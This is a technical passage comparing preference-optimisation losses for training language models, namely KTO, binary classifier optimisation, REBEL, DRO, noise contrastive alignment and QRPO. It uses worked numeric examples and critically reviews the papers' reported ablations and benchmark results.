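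| | Hard prompt | Easy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | +4.6 | +0.1 |
| Wrong response | −5.4 | −9.9 |
| Average over the optimal policy's own responses | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Correct response minus that average | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong response minus that average | −10.0 | −10.0 |

The two correct responses have the same reward, but the probability of the one to the hard prompt rises far more because it started much lower. A method that compared every log-ratio with a fixed threshold of 1 nat would count the correct response to the easy prompt as a failure.

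A level that works for both prompts is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses to each prompt, which is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model for that prompt. Log Z(x) is the same in every response's log-ratio, so subtracting the average removes it. At the optimal policy, the remainder is the response's reward minus the average reward of the policy's responses, divided by beta. In principle, a method can therefore cancel log Z(x) with a single judged response if it also has the average log-ratio of the policy's responses to the same prompt.

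### The KTO loss

KTO uses this average as its reference point, z0. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify the choice by assuming that people judge a response against everything the model might have written. The value of a response then depends on its label:

> value of a desirable response = desirable weight × σ(beta × (log-ratio − z0))
>
> value of an undesirable response = undesirable weight × σ(beta × (z0 − log-ratio))
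>
> KTO loss = average over the data of (weight − value)

Subtracting z0 turns the log-ratio into a gain or a loss relative to the reference point. The logistic function σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, so each further nat adds less value once a response is far from that point. Beta sets how soon this levelling-off begins. The two weights, both 1 by default, set how much each kind of label counts, and the leading "weight" in the loss function only keeps it from going negative. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) still starts from this loss function to train models that write code.

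Each training step raises the log-probability of a desirable response, or lowers that of an undesirable one, with a force of

> weight × beta × σ(beta × (log-ratio − z0)) × σ(−beta × (log-ratio − z0))

The product of the two σ terms is 0.25 at the reference point and shrinks in both directions. With beta at 0.1, it is 0.007 for a response 50 nats away. In DPO, by contrast, the update grows as the model contradicts a label more strongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in KTO's behaviour, because a desirable response that the policy finds extremely unlikely may simply have the wrong label. The same property can make KTO ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn, in which case Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower beta and more passes through the data.

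When users disagree about a response, the desirable and undesirable labels push its probability in opposite directions. If 60% of them call it desirable, the net upward push is one-fifth as strong as if they all did. But KTO's loss for that response keeps falling as its probability rises, so in the limit KTO treats a 60% approval rate like a 100% one. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that with equal weights KTO resolves contradictions in favour of the majority, which conflicts with many theories of fairness.

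### Estimating the reference point

Computing z0 exactly would require sampling responses from the policy throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it from the microbatch, the small group of examples that the hardware processes together. They pair each prompt with the next example's response, so the question about boiling an egg might get an answer meant for a translation request. They compute the log-ratio of each mismatched pair, average the results, and replace a negative average with zero. Mismatched log-ratios of +1.5, +0.9, −0.2 and +1.8 give a z0 of 1.0. Log-ratios of +0.6, −1.4, +0.2 and −0.8 average −0.35, so z0 is 0.

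Estimating the reference point z0 takes one extra forward pass and a microbatch of at least two examples. No gradient flows through z0, so training cannot lower the loss by moving it.

KTO's estimate of the reference point is biased because the mismatched responses come from the dataset, where they answer other prompts, rather than from the policy. Setting negative averages to zero pushes the estimate up but also makes it less variable. Another bias pushes it down, because the policy may learn to make an undesirable response less likely after any prompt, which lowers that response's log-ratio in the mismatched pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid using the correctly matched responses because people often chose them as clear examples of good or bad answers, so their log-ratios are unusually large. They also argue that a person's own reference point would be biased towards the responses that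 person had recently judged.

A more serious limitation for log Z(x) is that every example in the microbatch shares one z0. Even a perfect average over the hard and easy prompts above would be about 2.3 nats. The correct answer to the hard prompt would then be more than 2 nats above the reference point, and the equally correct answer to the easy prompt would be more than 2 nats below it. Averaging across prompts therefore breaks the cancellation that justifies the definition of z0.

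A developer can skip estimating z0 and set it to 0 if the model has already gone through SFT on the same responses that serve as desirable feedback, and that SFT model is the reference. The policy has then already learned those responses, and the estimate quickly approaches zero anyway. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary if there was no SFT stage or the SFT data came from elsewhere.

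Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, replace the mismatched pairs with the correctly matched responses in the batch and use their mean log-ratio as the reference point. Training already needs these log-ratios, whereas scoring extra mismatched pairs would take much more computation. Diffusion language models refine a whole response in parallel instead of writing it from left to right, and estimating the probability of a response takes many evaluations. Jindal and colleagues prove that, among all reference points shared by a batch, the mean minimises the noise that the probability estimates add to the centred scores. With this reference point, their model had an adjusted win rate against its starting point of 65.9% on one dataset and 62.3% on UltraFeedback. The mean can be negative, unlike KTO's z0, but it is still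 one number for many prompts.

### How KTO responds to a prompt offset

In the running example, beta is 0.1 and the two log-ratios are +2 and −3. Suppose the better response is labeled desirable, the worse one is labeled undesirable, and z0 stays at 1.

| | Before | After both log-ratios fall by 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Value of desirable response | 0.525 | 0.289 |
| Value of undesirable response | 0.599 | 0.802 |
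| KTO loss, both responses | 0.876 | 0.909 |
| Upward force on desirable response | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Downward force on undesirable response | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| DPO loss | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The fall doesn't change DPO's loss, and DPO's upward and downward forces stay equal. KTO's loss rises slightly, and its upward force goes from 4% larger than the downward force to 30% larger, so training tends to bring the shared level back up. Comparison losses leave the shared level free, which *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* calls "likelihood underdetermination". KTO's reference point removes some of this freedom.

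However, the correction is weak and gets weaker as the problem gets worse. After a fall of 50 nats, the upward force on the desirable response is 3% of its original strength, because the response is so far below the reference point that the logistic function is nearly flat. Letting z0 move makes little difference, because it could drop at most from 1 to 0, which would change the two values after the 10-nat fall to 0.310 and 0.786.

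The KTO loss treats an offset the same way whether it comes from training that has gone wrong or from an ordinary difference between prompts. For example, it treats an easy prompt whose good responses have little room to gain probability like a prompt whose responses have become too unlikely.

### Which parts of the loss matter

Ethayarajh and colleagues changed one part of KTO at a time and used each version to train Zephyr-β-SFT, a derivative of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on UltraFeedback. They tested the resulting models on benchmarks including GSM8K, AlpacaEval 2 and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

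| Version of KTO | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| No reference point (z0 = 0) | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| Log of the logistic function as the value | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| Straight line as the value | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| No reference model, desirable weight 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Starting model, before KTO | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |

Removing the reference point lowered scores by 3.6 points on BBH and 4.0 on GSM8K but had almost no effect on AlpacaEval 2. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test on 200 problems. With so few problems, the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 5 points if the runs are treated as independent, so the 4.0-point drop could easily be due to chance. The experiment also tests only KTO's rough, shared estimate of z0, so it doesn't show how much an accurate reference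 point for each prompt would add.

Changing the shape of the value function hurt performance more. A linear value function never levels off, so it pushes every undesirable response down equally, however unlikely the response has already become, and BBH performance fell to 6.1. Taking the logarithm of the logistic function, as DPO does, lowered performance by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH. The logarithm keeps the push strong on examples that the policy gets badly wrong, so this result fits the idea that KTO benefits from ignoring them.

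### Weights, learning rate and beta

If a dataset has ten undesirable responses for every desirable one, equal weights produce ten downward pushes for each upward push. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

> (desirable weight × number of desirable examples) / (undesirable weight × number of undesirable examples)

lies between 1 and 1.5. With 1 desirable example to 10 undesirable ones, the undesirable weight stays at 1 and the desirable weight is between 10 and 15. For tasks where avoiding bad outputs matters more, such as preventing toxic text, they suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better.

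These weights also change which responses KTO promotes when users disagree. With equal weights, a response gains probability if more than half of its labels are desirable. If desirable labels have a weight of 10 and undesirable labels a weight of 1, the threshold drops to 1 in 11, or 9%, which is the share of desirable labels in the dataset. KTO therefore promotes responses that users like more often than the average response, even if most users don't like them. That is sensible if users rarely click thumbs-up, but a large weight also multiplies the effect of each mistaken thumbs-up by the same factor.

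The recommended range came from experiments and doesn't suit every dataset. On subsets of three human-feedback datasets, a ratio of 4 to 3 worked best, whichever label was rarer. On UltraFeedback, a ratio of 1 to 1 was better. With balanced UltraFeedback labels, raising the desirable weight from 1 to 1.33, which is within the recommended range, lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 45.4. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.5 lowered the score to 30.5. A developer with a validation set should therefore try several weights, starting from a ratio of 1.

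Without undesirable examples, KTO behaves much like SFT. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on desirable responses only, KTO with beta at 0.01 averaged 29.6 across six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for SFT on the same data. With beta at 0.1, KTO averaged 31.1, mostly because of a higher GSM8K score.

The learning rate affected results more than any other setting. The best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. For models with about 8 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with the AdamW optimiser, compared with the usual DPO default of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They attribute the difference to subtracting the reference point, which makes KTO's log-ratios smaller. Smaller models need lower rates. If the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable responses both fall during training, the rate is probably too high. Ideally, the rewards of undesirable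 responses fall while those of desirable responses rise, or stay level if the reference model is already good.

A beta of 0.1 works in most cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend values from 0.01 to 0.1 for a model already fine-tuned on the same data and from 0.1 to 0.5 when the reference model is strong. They suggest batch sizes between 8 and 128.

### Binary classifier optimisation

Sorting responses into good and bad is binary classification, for which the usual loss is binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) use the implicit reward as the classifier's score in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. The loss is then −log σ(implicit reward) for a desirable response and −log σ(−implicit reward) for an undesirable one.

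They prove that this loss is an upper bound on DPO's. Take a pair of responses and let a be the implicit reward of the good one and b the implicit reward of the bad one with its sign reversed. The margin in DPO is a + b. The two losses are

> DPO loss = log(1 + exp(−(a + b)))
>
> cross-entropy for both responses = log[(1 + exp(−a)) × (1 + exp(−b))]

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1 + exp(−(a + b)) + exp(−a) + exp(−b). The DPO loss is the logarithm of the first two terms, and the cross-entropy is the logarithm of all four. The last two terms are always positive, so the cross-entropy is always larger. If training brings the cross-entropy for a pair down to 0.1, its DPO loss is below 0.1. The proof uses pairs, but the cross-entropy is a sum of one term per response, so a developer can compute it without knowing which responses belong together.

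The bound is loose early in training. In the running example, where a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the DPO loss is 0.47 and the cross-entropy is 1.15. After both log-ratios fall by 10 nats, the DPO loss stays at 0.47 but the cross-entropy rises to 1.41.

Jung and colleagues tighten the bound with a reward shift, subtracting a constant, delta, from both implicit rewards before classifying them. Delta cancels in the DPO margin, so the bound holds for any delta. The excess terms exp(−a) and exp(−b) have a fixed product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when delta is midway between the two implicit rewards. For the fallen pair, delta is −1.05, and the cross-entropy returns to 1.15.

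A single response has no paired response with which to calculate a midpoint. Jung and colleagues therefore use the midpoint between the average implicit reward of all desirable responses and that of all undesirable ones, and smooth it with a moving average during training. Because the two classes count equally, delta doesn't depend on how common each label is. Jindal and colleagues' batch mean does depend on this. If one desirable response has a log-ratio of +2 and ten undesirable ones each have −3, the mean is −2.5 nats, barely above the undesirable responses, while the midpoint is −0.5.

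Delta can also be negative, unlike KTO's z0. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio is zero before training and must fall as the policy changes. Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's floor at zero hinders this fall by keeping the reference point above the level the average should reach. Delta avoids that problem, but it is one constant for the whole dataset and cannot remove each prompt's own offset.

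Suppose a dataset has two prompts, and the good and bad responses have implicit rewards of +0.2 and −0.3 on the first and −0.8 and −1.3 on the second. The gap is 0.5 on both prompts, but the ideal delta for each is the midpoint of its own rewards, −0.05 for the first and −1.05 for the second. The shared delta is −0.55, which puts the bad response to the first prompt above delta and the good response to the second below it. On the first prompt, the loss therefore pushes the bad response down harder than it pushes the good one up, and on the second it does the reverse. Some of the training moves the two prompts' reward levels closer together, which does nothing to separate good responses from bad ones. DRO, a method for single responses with a numerical reward, instead learns a separate level for each prompt.

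Cross-entropy gives the largest gradients to the examples that the model gets most wrong. For a desirable response whose implicit reward is 5 below the reference point, its gradient is about 150 times that of KTO's loss. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) lists this as the main benefit of binary classifier optimisation (BCO), because informative examples keep contributing to training. Cross-entropy also teaches the policy how much users agree, not only which side has the majority, because the loss for a response that 60% of users like is lowest at an implicit reward of delta + 0.41.

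KTO's ablation suggests the opposite, since taking the logarithm of the logistic function made the model much worse. But BCO also changes the reference point, so the ablation doesn't test it directly. Label noise may also determine which loss works better, since cross-entropy suits data with correct labels that are hard to fit, while KTO suits data with mistaken labels.

### When good and bad labels come from different tasks

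The proof that cross-entropy bounds the DPO loss assumes that good and bad responses answer the same prompts. Real feedback can break this assumption. If a model writes good conversation but often fails at factual questions, most thumbs-up labels will be on conversations and most thumbs-down labels on questions. A classifier can then lower its loss by recognising the task. In practice, the policy learns prompt offsets that make all the recorded answers to factual questions less likely, including the good ones, and all the recorded conversational replies more likely.

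Jung and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the loss of each undesirable example by a density ratio, the prompt's frequency among desirable examples divided by its frequency among undesirable ones. They estimate the ratio with a second classifier that predicts the label from the prompt alone. When the two labels are equally common overall, the ratio is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up divided by that of a thumbs-down. A factual question with a 20% chance of a thumbs-up gets a weight of 0.25, and a conversational prompt with a 50% chance gets a weight of 1. After reweighting, good and bad labels balance for each type of prompt, so the type of prompt no longer helps predict the label. The second classifier takes little compute, since it consists of a frozen text-embedding model with 137 million parameters and eight logistic regressions whose predictions are combined.

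Jung and colleagues first tested the method on two of UltraFeedback's sources, user conversations from ShareGPT and tasks from the FLAN collection, varying how unevenly their prompts were split between good and bad labels. At one uneven setting, KTO and unweighted BCO both did worse on FLAN prompts than the SFT model they started from. Reweighted BCO did better than the SFT model throughout.

In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues imitated feedback on a deployed product. They kept only the UltraFeedback responses written by one model and labelled each response thumbs-up if its helpfulness score was 5 and thumbs-down otherwise. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this produced roughly balanced labels on conversational prompts but few thumbs-up labels on FLAN and question-answering prompts. They repeated the procedure with two Llama 2 chat models and trained two base models on each of the three datasets.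 Reweighting improved the result in all six cases. KTO did not improve StableLM-2-1.6B, the smaller base model, on either Llama 2 dataset.

For StableLM trained on the GPT-3.5 Turbo data, they also measured each component's contribution to the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses:

| Training loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.18% |
| Cross-entropy and reward shift | 13.75% |
| Cross-entropy and reweighting | 14.84% |
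| Cross-entropy, reward shift and reweighting | 16.16% |
| The same, with one logistic regression instead of eight | 14.60% |

Reweighting helped more than the reward shift. Jung and colleagues emphasise combining the two, but the separate gains add up to 4.2 points and the combined gain is 4.0, so the components look independent rather than mutually reinforcing. The last row shows that much of the benefit depends on estimating the density ratio well. These numbers need some caution because the results for one regression and eight are 21.59% and 25.09% in the paper's text but 14.60% and 16.16% in the table.

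The comparison with KTO is also inconclusive. Jung and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, one-fifth of the starting point that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, although a model as small as StableLM may need a lower rate. The finding that reweighting improves BCO is more secure, because both versions used the same settings.

Reweighting gives the least weight to failures on the tasks where the model fails most often, and those may be the failures a developer most wants to correct. Jung and colleagues tried the reverse, leaving undesirable examples alone and giving extra weight to desirable examples from tasks where they were rare. This worked best on data from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but did worse than no reweighting on the GPT-3.5 Turbo data. In the 2025 revision of the paper, BCO means cross-entropy with the reward shift alone, so software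 that offers BCO may not include reweighting.

### What prospect theory contributes

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a bet with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. Its expected value is $60, but most people would accept a much smaller guaranteed payment instead. Prospect theory explains such choices by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, respond less to each additional dollar as the amount grows, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and overestimate the chances of extreme outcomes.

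Of the elements of prospect theory, the reference point has the clearest counterpart in KTO. It doesn't need a psychological justification, because subtracting the policy's average log-ratio for a prompt removes log Z(x).

Prospect theory motivates an S-shaped value function, but not the particular one in KTO. In Kahneman and Tversky's function, the value of a gain is the gain raised to the power of 0.88, so the curve bends only slightly. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The original curve is still 76% as steep at a distance of 100 from the reference point as at a distance of 10, while the logistic curve with beta at 0.1 is less than a thousandth as steep at 100 as at 10. KTO's tendency to ignore extreme examples, which Ethayarajh and colleagues offer as one reason for its success, therefore comes from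 the logistic function.

KTO's default loss function includes almost no loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky's median participant weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO weights desirable and undesirable examples equally by default, and its recommended range gives desirable examples equal or greater influence. The weights also depend on an example's label, not on whether it falls above or below the reference point. A desirable response below the reference point counts as a loss in prospect theory, but KTO gives it the same weight as one above it. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave a version that distinguishes the two cases to future work.

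KTO omits the fourth feature of prospect theory, the distortion of probabilities, on the grounds that people never see a language model's full distribution of responses. Liu and colleagues later restored it in variants of DPO, KTO and other methods. They assume that the distortion has the same shape as it does for money, because nobody can measure how people perceive probabilities over so many possible outputs.

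Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a wider family of "human-aware losses", which score a response relative to a reference point. DPO and the clipped form of PPO both belong to it. In their comparison, these two did at least as well as two methods outside the family at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The four methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that resemblance to human psychology caused the difference. The definition also doesn't require loss aversion or an S-shaped curve, so membership is weak evidence that a loss matches how people judge.

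Another difficulty is that users never see what KTO treats as an outcome, which is a log-ratio measuring how much a response's probability has changed since training began. In a gambling experiment, the outcome is an amount of money that the participant can see. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and they leave open which function and reference point would describe that perception.

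## Scalar ratings used directly

Scores show how far apart two responses are, and they can also be compared across prompts. If a response to the egg question gets 4.5, a response to another prompt that gets 4.5 should be about as good, even though nobody has compared the two. That holds only if raters use the scale the same way on every prompt.

### How consistently people use a scale

Suppose one rater is a point more generous than another. If the generous rater scores both A and B, the difference between them is still 2.5, but if that rater scores only B and the other scores A, it shrinks to 1.5. Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. Someone who uses the whole range from 1 to 5 will report larger differences than someone who stays between 3 and 4, even when each scores both responses.

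Raising every score for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the optimal policy, but when different people score responses to the same prompt, differences in their generosity distort the comparison. If the logs identify the rater, a developer can subtract each person's average score and divide by the spread of that person's scores, but this assumes that everyone saw responses of similar quality.

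Five-point scales are also coarse. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses to the same prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then say which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could not declare a tie between two valid responses. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators' combined preference still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons make finer distinctions than ratings.

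Some of that 45.5% could be due to chance. Three to five people judged each pair, and the combined verdict was the rounded average of the three most similar judgements. If two responses were equally good and annotators picked "slightly better" at random, three annotators would all agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always would. The annotators also saw both responses while rating them, so ratings of responses seen alone might match comparisons less well.

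### Fitting differences in score

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, fit the policy to the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels:

> REBEL loss = (beta × (log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B) − (score of A − score of B))²

In the running example, the loss is zero if the scores differ by 0.5. IPO is the special case in which every pair has a score difference of 0.5. REBEL gives a larger target to pairs with larger score differences and a target of zero to ties, so close pairs can stay in the dataset.

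The target depends on the units of the score. With beta at 0.1, the egg ratings of 4.5 and 2 give a target gap of 25 nats. Rescaling the ratings from 1–5 to 0–1 reduces the gap to 6.25 nats. A developer therefore has to choose beta again for each scale, and a rater who spreads scores twice as widely doubles the target.

In the original method, the developer samples one response from the current policy and a second from either the policy or an existing dataset, scores both, fits the loss and repeats. Each round computes log-ratios relative to the previous round's policy. This procedure requires a scorer for new responses, but the loss also works on a fixed dataset with two scored responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal if it fits the score differences between all possible responses. With only two responses per prompt, the loss leaves the prompt offset as unconstrained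 as DPO does.

Reward-aware preference optimisation, which Nvidia used to train Nemotron-4 340B, has the same target but penalises errors differently. It multiplies the score difference by a constant, converts the result into a probability with the logistic function, and trains DPO's modelled probability to match. If the constant is 0.2, the egg ratings give σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is lowest when the DPO margin is 0.5. This is equivalent to including a pair in both orders with weights of 0.62 and 0.38, except that the weights come from scores instead of a count of annotators. Very large differences matter less than in REBEL, because the logistic function maps scaled differences of 5 and 10 to nearly the same probability.

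Two simpler changes to DPO use the strength of a preference, which Wang and colleagues code as 1, 2 or 3. Margin DPO subtracts the strength from the margin inside the logistic function, and Scaled DPO multiplies the whole loss by it. At the running example's margin of 0.5, the loss for a preference of strength 3 is 2.58 under Margin DPO and 1.42 under Scaled DPO, compared with 0.47 under ordinary DPO. Scaling gives strong preferences more weight, but there is still no finite margin that minimizes the pair's loss.

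Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with all three versions. On Arena-Hard, ordinary DPO scored 52.8, Margin DPO 52.6 and Scaled DPO 52.9, each with a confidence interval of about 3 points either way. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 respectively, with standard errors of about 1.7. Wang and colleagues prefer Scaled DPO, which had the best MT-Bench score, but these results don't show that using preference strength improved the policy. All three versions scored slightly below the starting model's 55.7 on Arena-Hard.

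### A learned value for each prompt

DRO, or Direct Reward Optimisation, is designed for data with one scored response at a time. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, keep the term beta log Z(x) and train a second network to predict it from the prompt. They call the prediction the value, V(x):

> DRO loss = ½ × (score − V(x) − beta × log-ratio)²

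The discussion of KTO used a hard prompt and an easy prompt, which the reference model answers correctly 1% and 90% of the time. The right values for these prompts are 0.54 and 0.99, which make the targets match the log-ratios of the optimal policy. A single value halfway between them, shared by both prompts, would set a target of about +2.4 nats for a correct response to either. That target is impossible on the easy prompt, because correct responses already have 90% of the probability and cannot become ten times as likely.

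Errors in the value V(x) matter because the target is the score minus V(x), divided by beta. With beta at 0.1, an error of 0.05 in V(x) moves the target by 0.5 nats. In reinforcement learning on fresh samples from the policy, subtracting a wrong value makes training noisier but leaves the average update unchanged. Richemond and colleagues point out that when the responses come from another model, a wrong value does change the average update and so biases the policy.

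They also prove that only the optimal policy and the true value together minimise the loss, provided the data can include every response the reference model might write. A real dataset with one response per prompt falls far short of this condition. If the only response to a prompt scores 0.8, setting V(x) to 0.8 brings the loss to zero before the policy has learned anything. DRO can therefore learn from such data only to the extent that the value network generalises across similar prompts instead of memorising each score.

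V(x) depends only on the prompt, so DRO can correct for a tendency to score all answers to medical questions harshly, but not for differences in how generously individual raters score.

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on two T5 models, using UltraFeedback as the dataset and Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. They averaged the win rates over five sets of 1,000 test prompts.

| Comparison | T5, 770 million parameters | T5, 3 billion parameters |
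|---|---|---|
| DRO against the SFT model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the SFT model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO beat KTO at both sizes, but it also had more information, because it trained on the scores while KTO received only a label for whether each score was above the batch average. KTO did best with a beta of 5.0, the highest of the three values tried, so a wider search might have improved its results. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO is even more sensitive to the learning rate than to beta. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how well DRO works when each prompt has only one.

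An ablation gives more direct evidence about the prompt offset. When Richemond and colleagues replaced the separate values with a single value for the whole batch, the smaller model's win rate against the SFT model fell from 76.6% to 72.1% after 10,000 training steps. Both versions used scores, so richer feedback can't explain the difference. But in one place they describe the separate values as one per token, so the gain may not come entirely from separating prompts.

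Combining the policy and the value in one network lowered the win rate to 55.5%. DRO therefore needs a second trained network, which uses much of the memory that offline methods usually save.

### Estimating the level from a group

When each prompt has several scored responses, the group itself provides an estimate of Z(x). Noise contrastive alignment has two versions, and only one of them uses that estimate. Both begin by turning the K scores for a prompt into weights that sum to one:

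> weight of response i = exp(score i / alpha) / sum of exp(score j / alpha) over the group

The first version, InfoNCA, trains the policy so that the exponentiated implicit rewards, divided by their sum, match these weights. Z(x) cancels, as in Plackett-Luce. With two responses, as alpha approaches zero, the better response gets all the weight and the loss becomes DPO's. With alpha at 1, the egg ratings give weights of 0.92 and 0.08, and the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 2.5.

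The second version, NCA, scores each response separately:

> NCA loss = −sum of [weight i × log σ(implicit reward i) + (1/K) × log σ(−implicit reward i)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives each response its own target, score/alpha minus the logarithm of the group's average of exp(score/alpha). For A and B, the targets are +0.61 and −1.89. They still differ by 2.5, but lowering both log-ratios now raises the loss.

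If beta is 1 and the responses come from the reference model, the subtracted logarithm estimates log Z(x) from K samples. With a smaller beta, it is no longer the right normalising constant, though it still sets the overall level of the targets. Subtracting it also caps each response's target at log K, which is 0.69 for a pair and 1.39 for a group of four, however high its score.

### Replacing the score with a quantile

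QRPO makes Z(x) computable by replacing the original reward with a quantile reward. For each prompt, Matrenok and colleagues sample responses from the reference model and score them. The quantile reward of a training response is the share of those samples that score no higher. A response that scores at least as high as 90% of them has a quantile reward of 0.9, whatever the original units.

If scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. That is true for every prompt, easy or hard. Z(x), the average of exp(quantile/beta) over those responses, is therefore the same for every prompt:

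> Z = beta × (exp(1/beta) − 1)
>
> QRPO loss = (quantile − beta × log Z − beta × log-ratio)²

With beta at 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and beta log Z is 0.77. A response at the 77th percentile should keep its original probability, and the loss gives every other response a specific target:

| Quantile among the reference model's responses | Target log-ratio | Probability relative to the reference model |
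|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +2.3 nats | 10 times |
| 0.90 | +1.3 | 3.7 times |
| 0.77 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.50 | −2.7 | 1/15 |
| 0.10 | −6.7 | 1/800 |

If the two responses in the running example are at the 90th percentile and the median, their log-ratios of +2 and −3 are already close to the targets, and the loss for both is 0.006. After both log-ratios fall by 10 nats, the loss is 1.93. The correction grows in proportion to the distance from the target, whereas KTO's correction weakens as the log-ratios fall.

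Training responses can still become less likely. At beta 0.1, 77% of the reference model's own responses have targets below zero, so the break-even quantile is 0.77. It rises to 0.95 at beta 0.01 and 0.99 at beta 0.001. On a dataset where the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45, Matrenok and colleagues found that the preferred responses became more likely at beta 0.1, but both kinds became less likely at beta 0.01 or lower.

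Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results at beta 0.0003. At that value, the target for a median response is about −1,660 nats, so training lowers the response's probability without ever getting close to the target. An exact Z offers little protection here. Progress depends on the lost probability moving to better responses that are not in the data, and the researchers saw models trained with small values of beta improve quickly and later deteriorate sharply. They consider such values unsuitable for training a model on many tasks and recommend several rounds at a larger beta, with a new reference model each time.

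To compute the quantiles, QRPO needs scores for fresh samples from the reference model. A log of human ratings covers only the recorded responses, so the developer also needs a scorer that can rate the fresh samples on the same scale, such as a reward model or an automatic check. Drawing three samples for each of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 training prompts means generating and scoring about 183,000 extra responses before training starts. The developer can reuse these samples as training data.

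More samples make the quantile estimate more precise. For a response at the 90th percentile, ten samples give a standard error of 0.095, which becomes an error of 0.95 nats in the target when beta is 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues found that performance rose steadily with the number of samples when the training responses also came from the reference model. When a stronger model had written them, one to three samples were enough, because most of its responses beat nearly all the samples.

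Quantiles also discard how much better one response is than another, which was one of the reasons to collect scores. A response slightly better than every sample and one far better both get 1.0. Applying a function to the quantile can restore some of the reward's shape, since Z remains a one-dimensional integral that a computer can evaluate. For example, mapping quantiles back to a standard normal distribution gives log Z = 1/(2 × beta²). At beta 0.1, the break-even point is then five standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who changes the shape of the reward must also change beta. In preliminary experiments, the logarithm of the quantile worked slightly worse than the quantile itself.

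### Coarse scores and pass/fail checks

The formula for Z assumes that ties are rare, which is reasonable for a reward model's output but not for a five-point scale. Suppose the reference model's responses to a prompt are rated 3 in 20% of cases, 4 in 50% and 5 in 30%. A response rated 5 has a quantile of 1, so the continuous formula sets its target probability at ten times its probability under the reference model. Responses rated 5 already have 30% of the probability, so their targets would add up to 300%, which is impossible.

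For scores with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues instead estimate how often each score occurs and calculate Z from those frequencies. In this example, the target for a 5 falls from +2.3 nats to +1.1. The estimate differs for each prompt, so Z is no longer exact, but a few frequencies are much easier to estimate than the tail of a continuous distribution.

With pass/fail checks, quantiles can also nearly erase the difference between passing and failing. If the reference model passes 1% of the time, a failed response scores at least as high as 99% of the samples, so its quantile is 0.99, while a passing response has a quantile of 1. At beta 0.1, the target for the pass is then only +0.1 nats, compared with +4.6 using the original scores of 0 and 1. Counting only the samples that score strictly lower would bring it back to +4.6, so on hard problems, whether there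 is much signal depends on how ties are counted.

Matrenok and colleagues derive a version of their method for discrete scores but leave testing it on binary rewards to future work. For pass/fail data, keeping the 0/1 score and calculating Z(x) from the pass rate is simpler. But the pass rate has to be estimated from samples, and if the true rate is 1%, a set of 20 samples will contain no passes 82% of the time.

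### QRPO's results

Matrenok and colleagues tested QRPO on programming problems from LeetCode, where the score was the share of test cases that a program passed. They avoided an all-or-nothing score partly because some problems have badly specified edge cases, and a program that passed 99% of the tests would have counted as a failure. The starting model generated 20 programs for each problem, which the researchers grouped into ten random pairs. DPO and SimPO used the pairs as preferences, while REBEL and QRPO used the scores.

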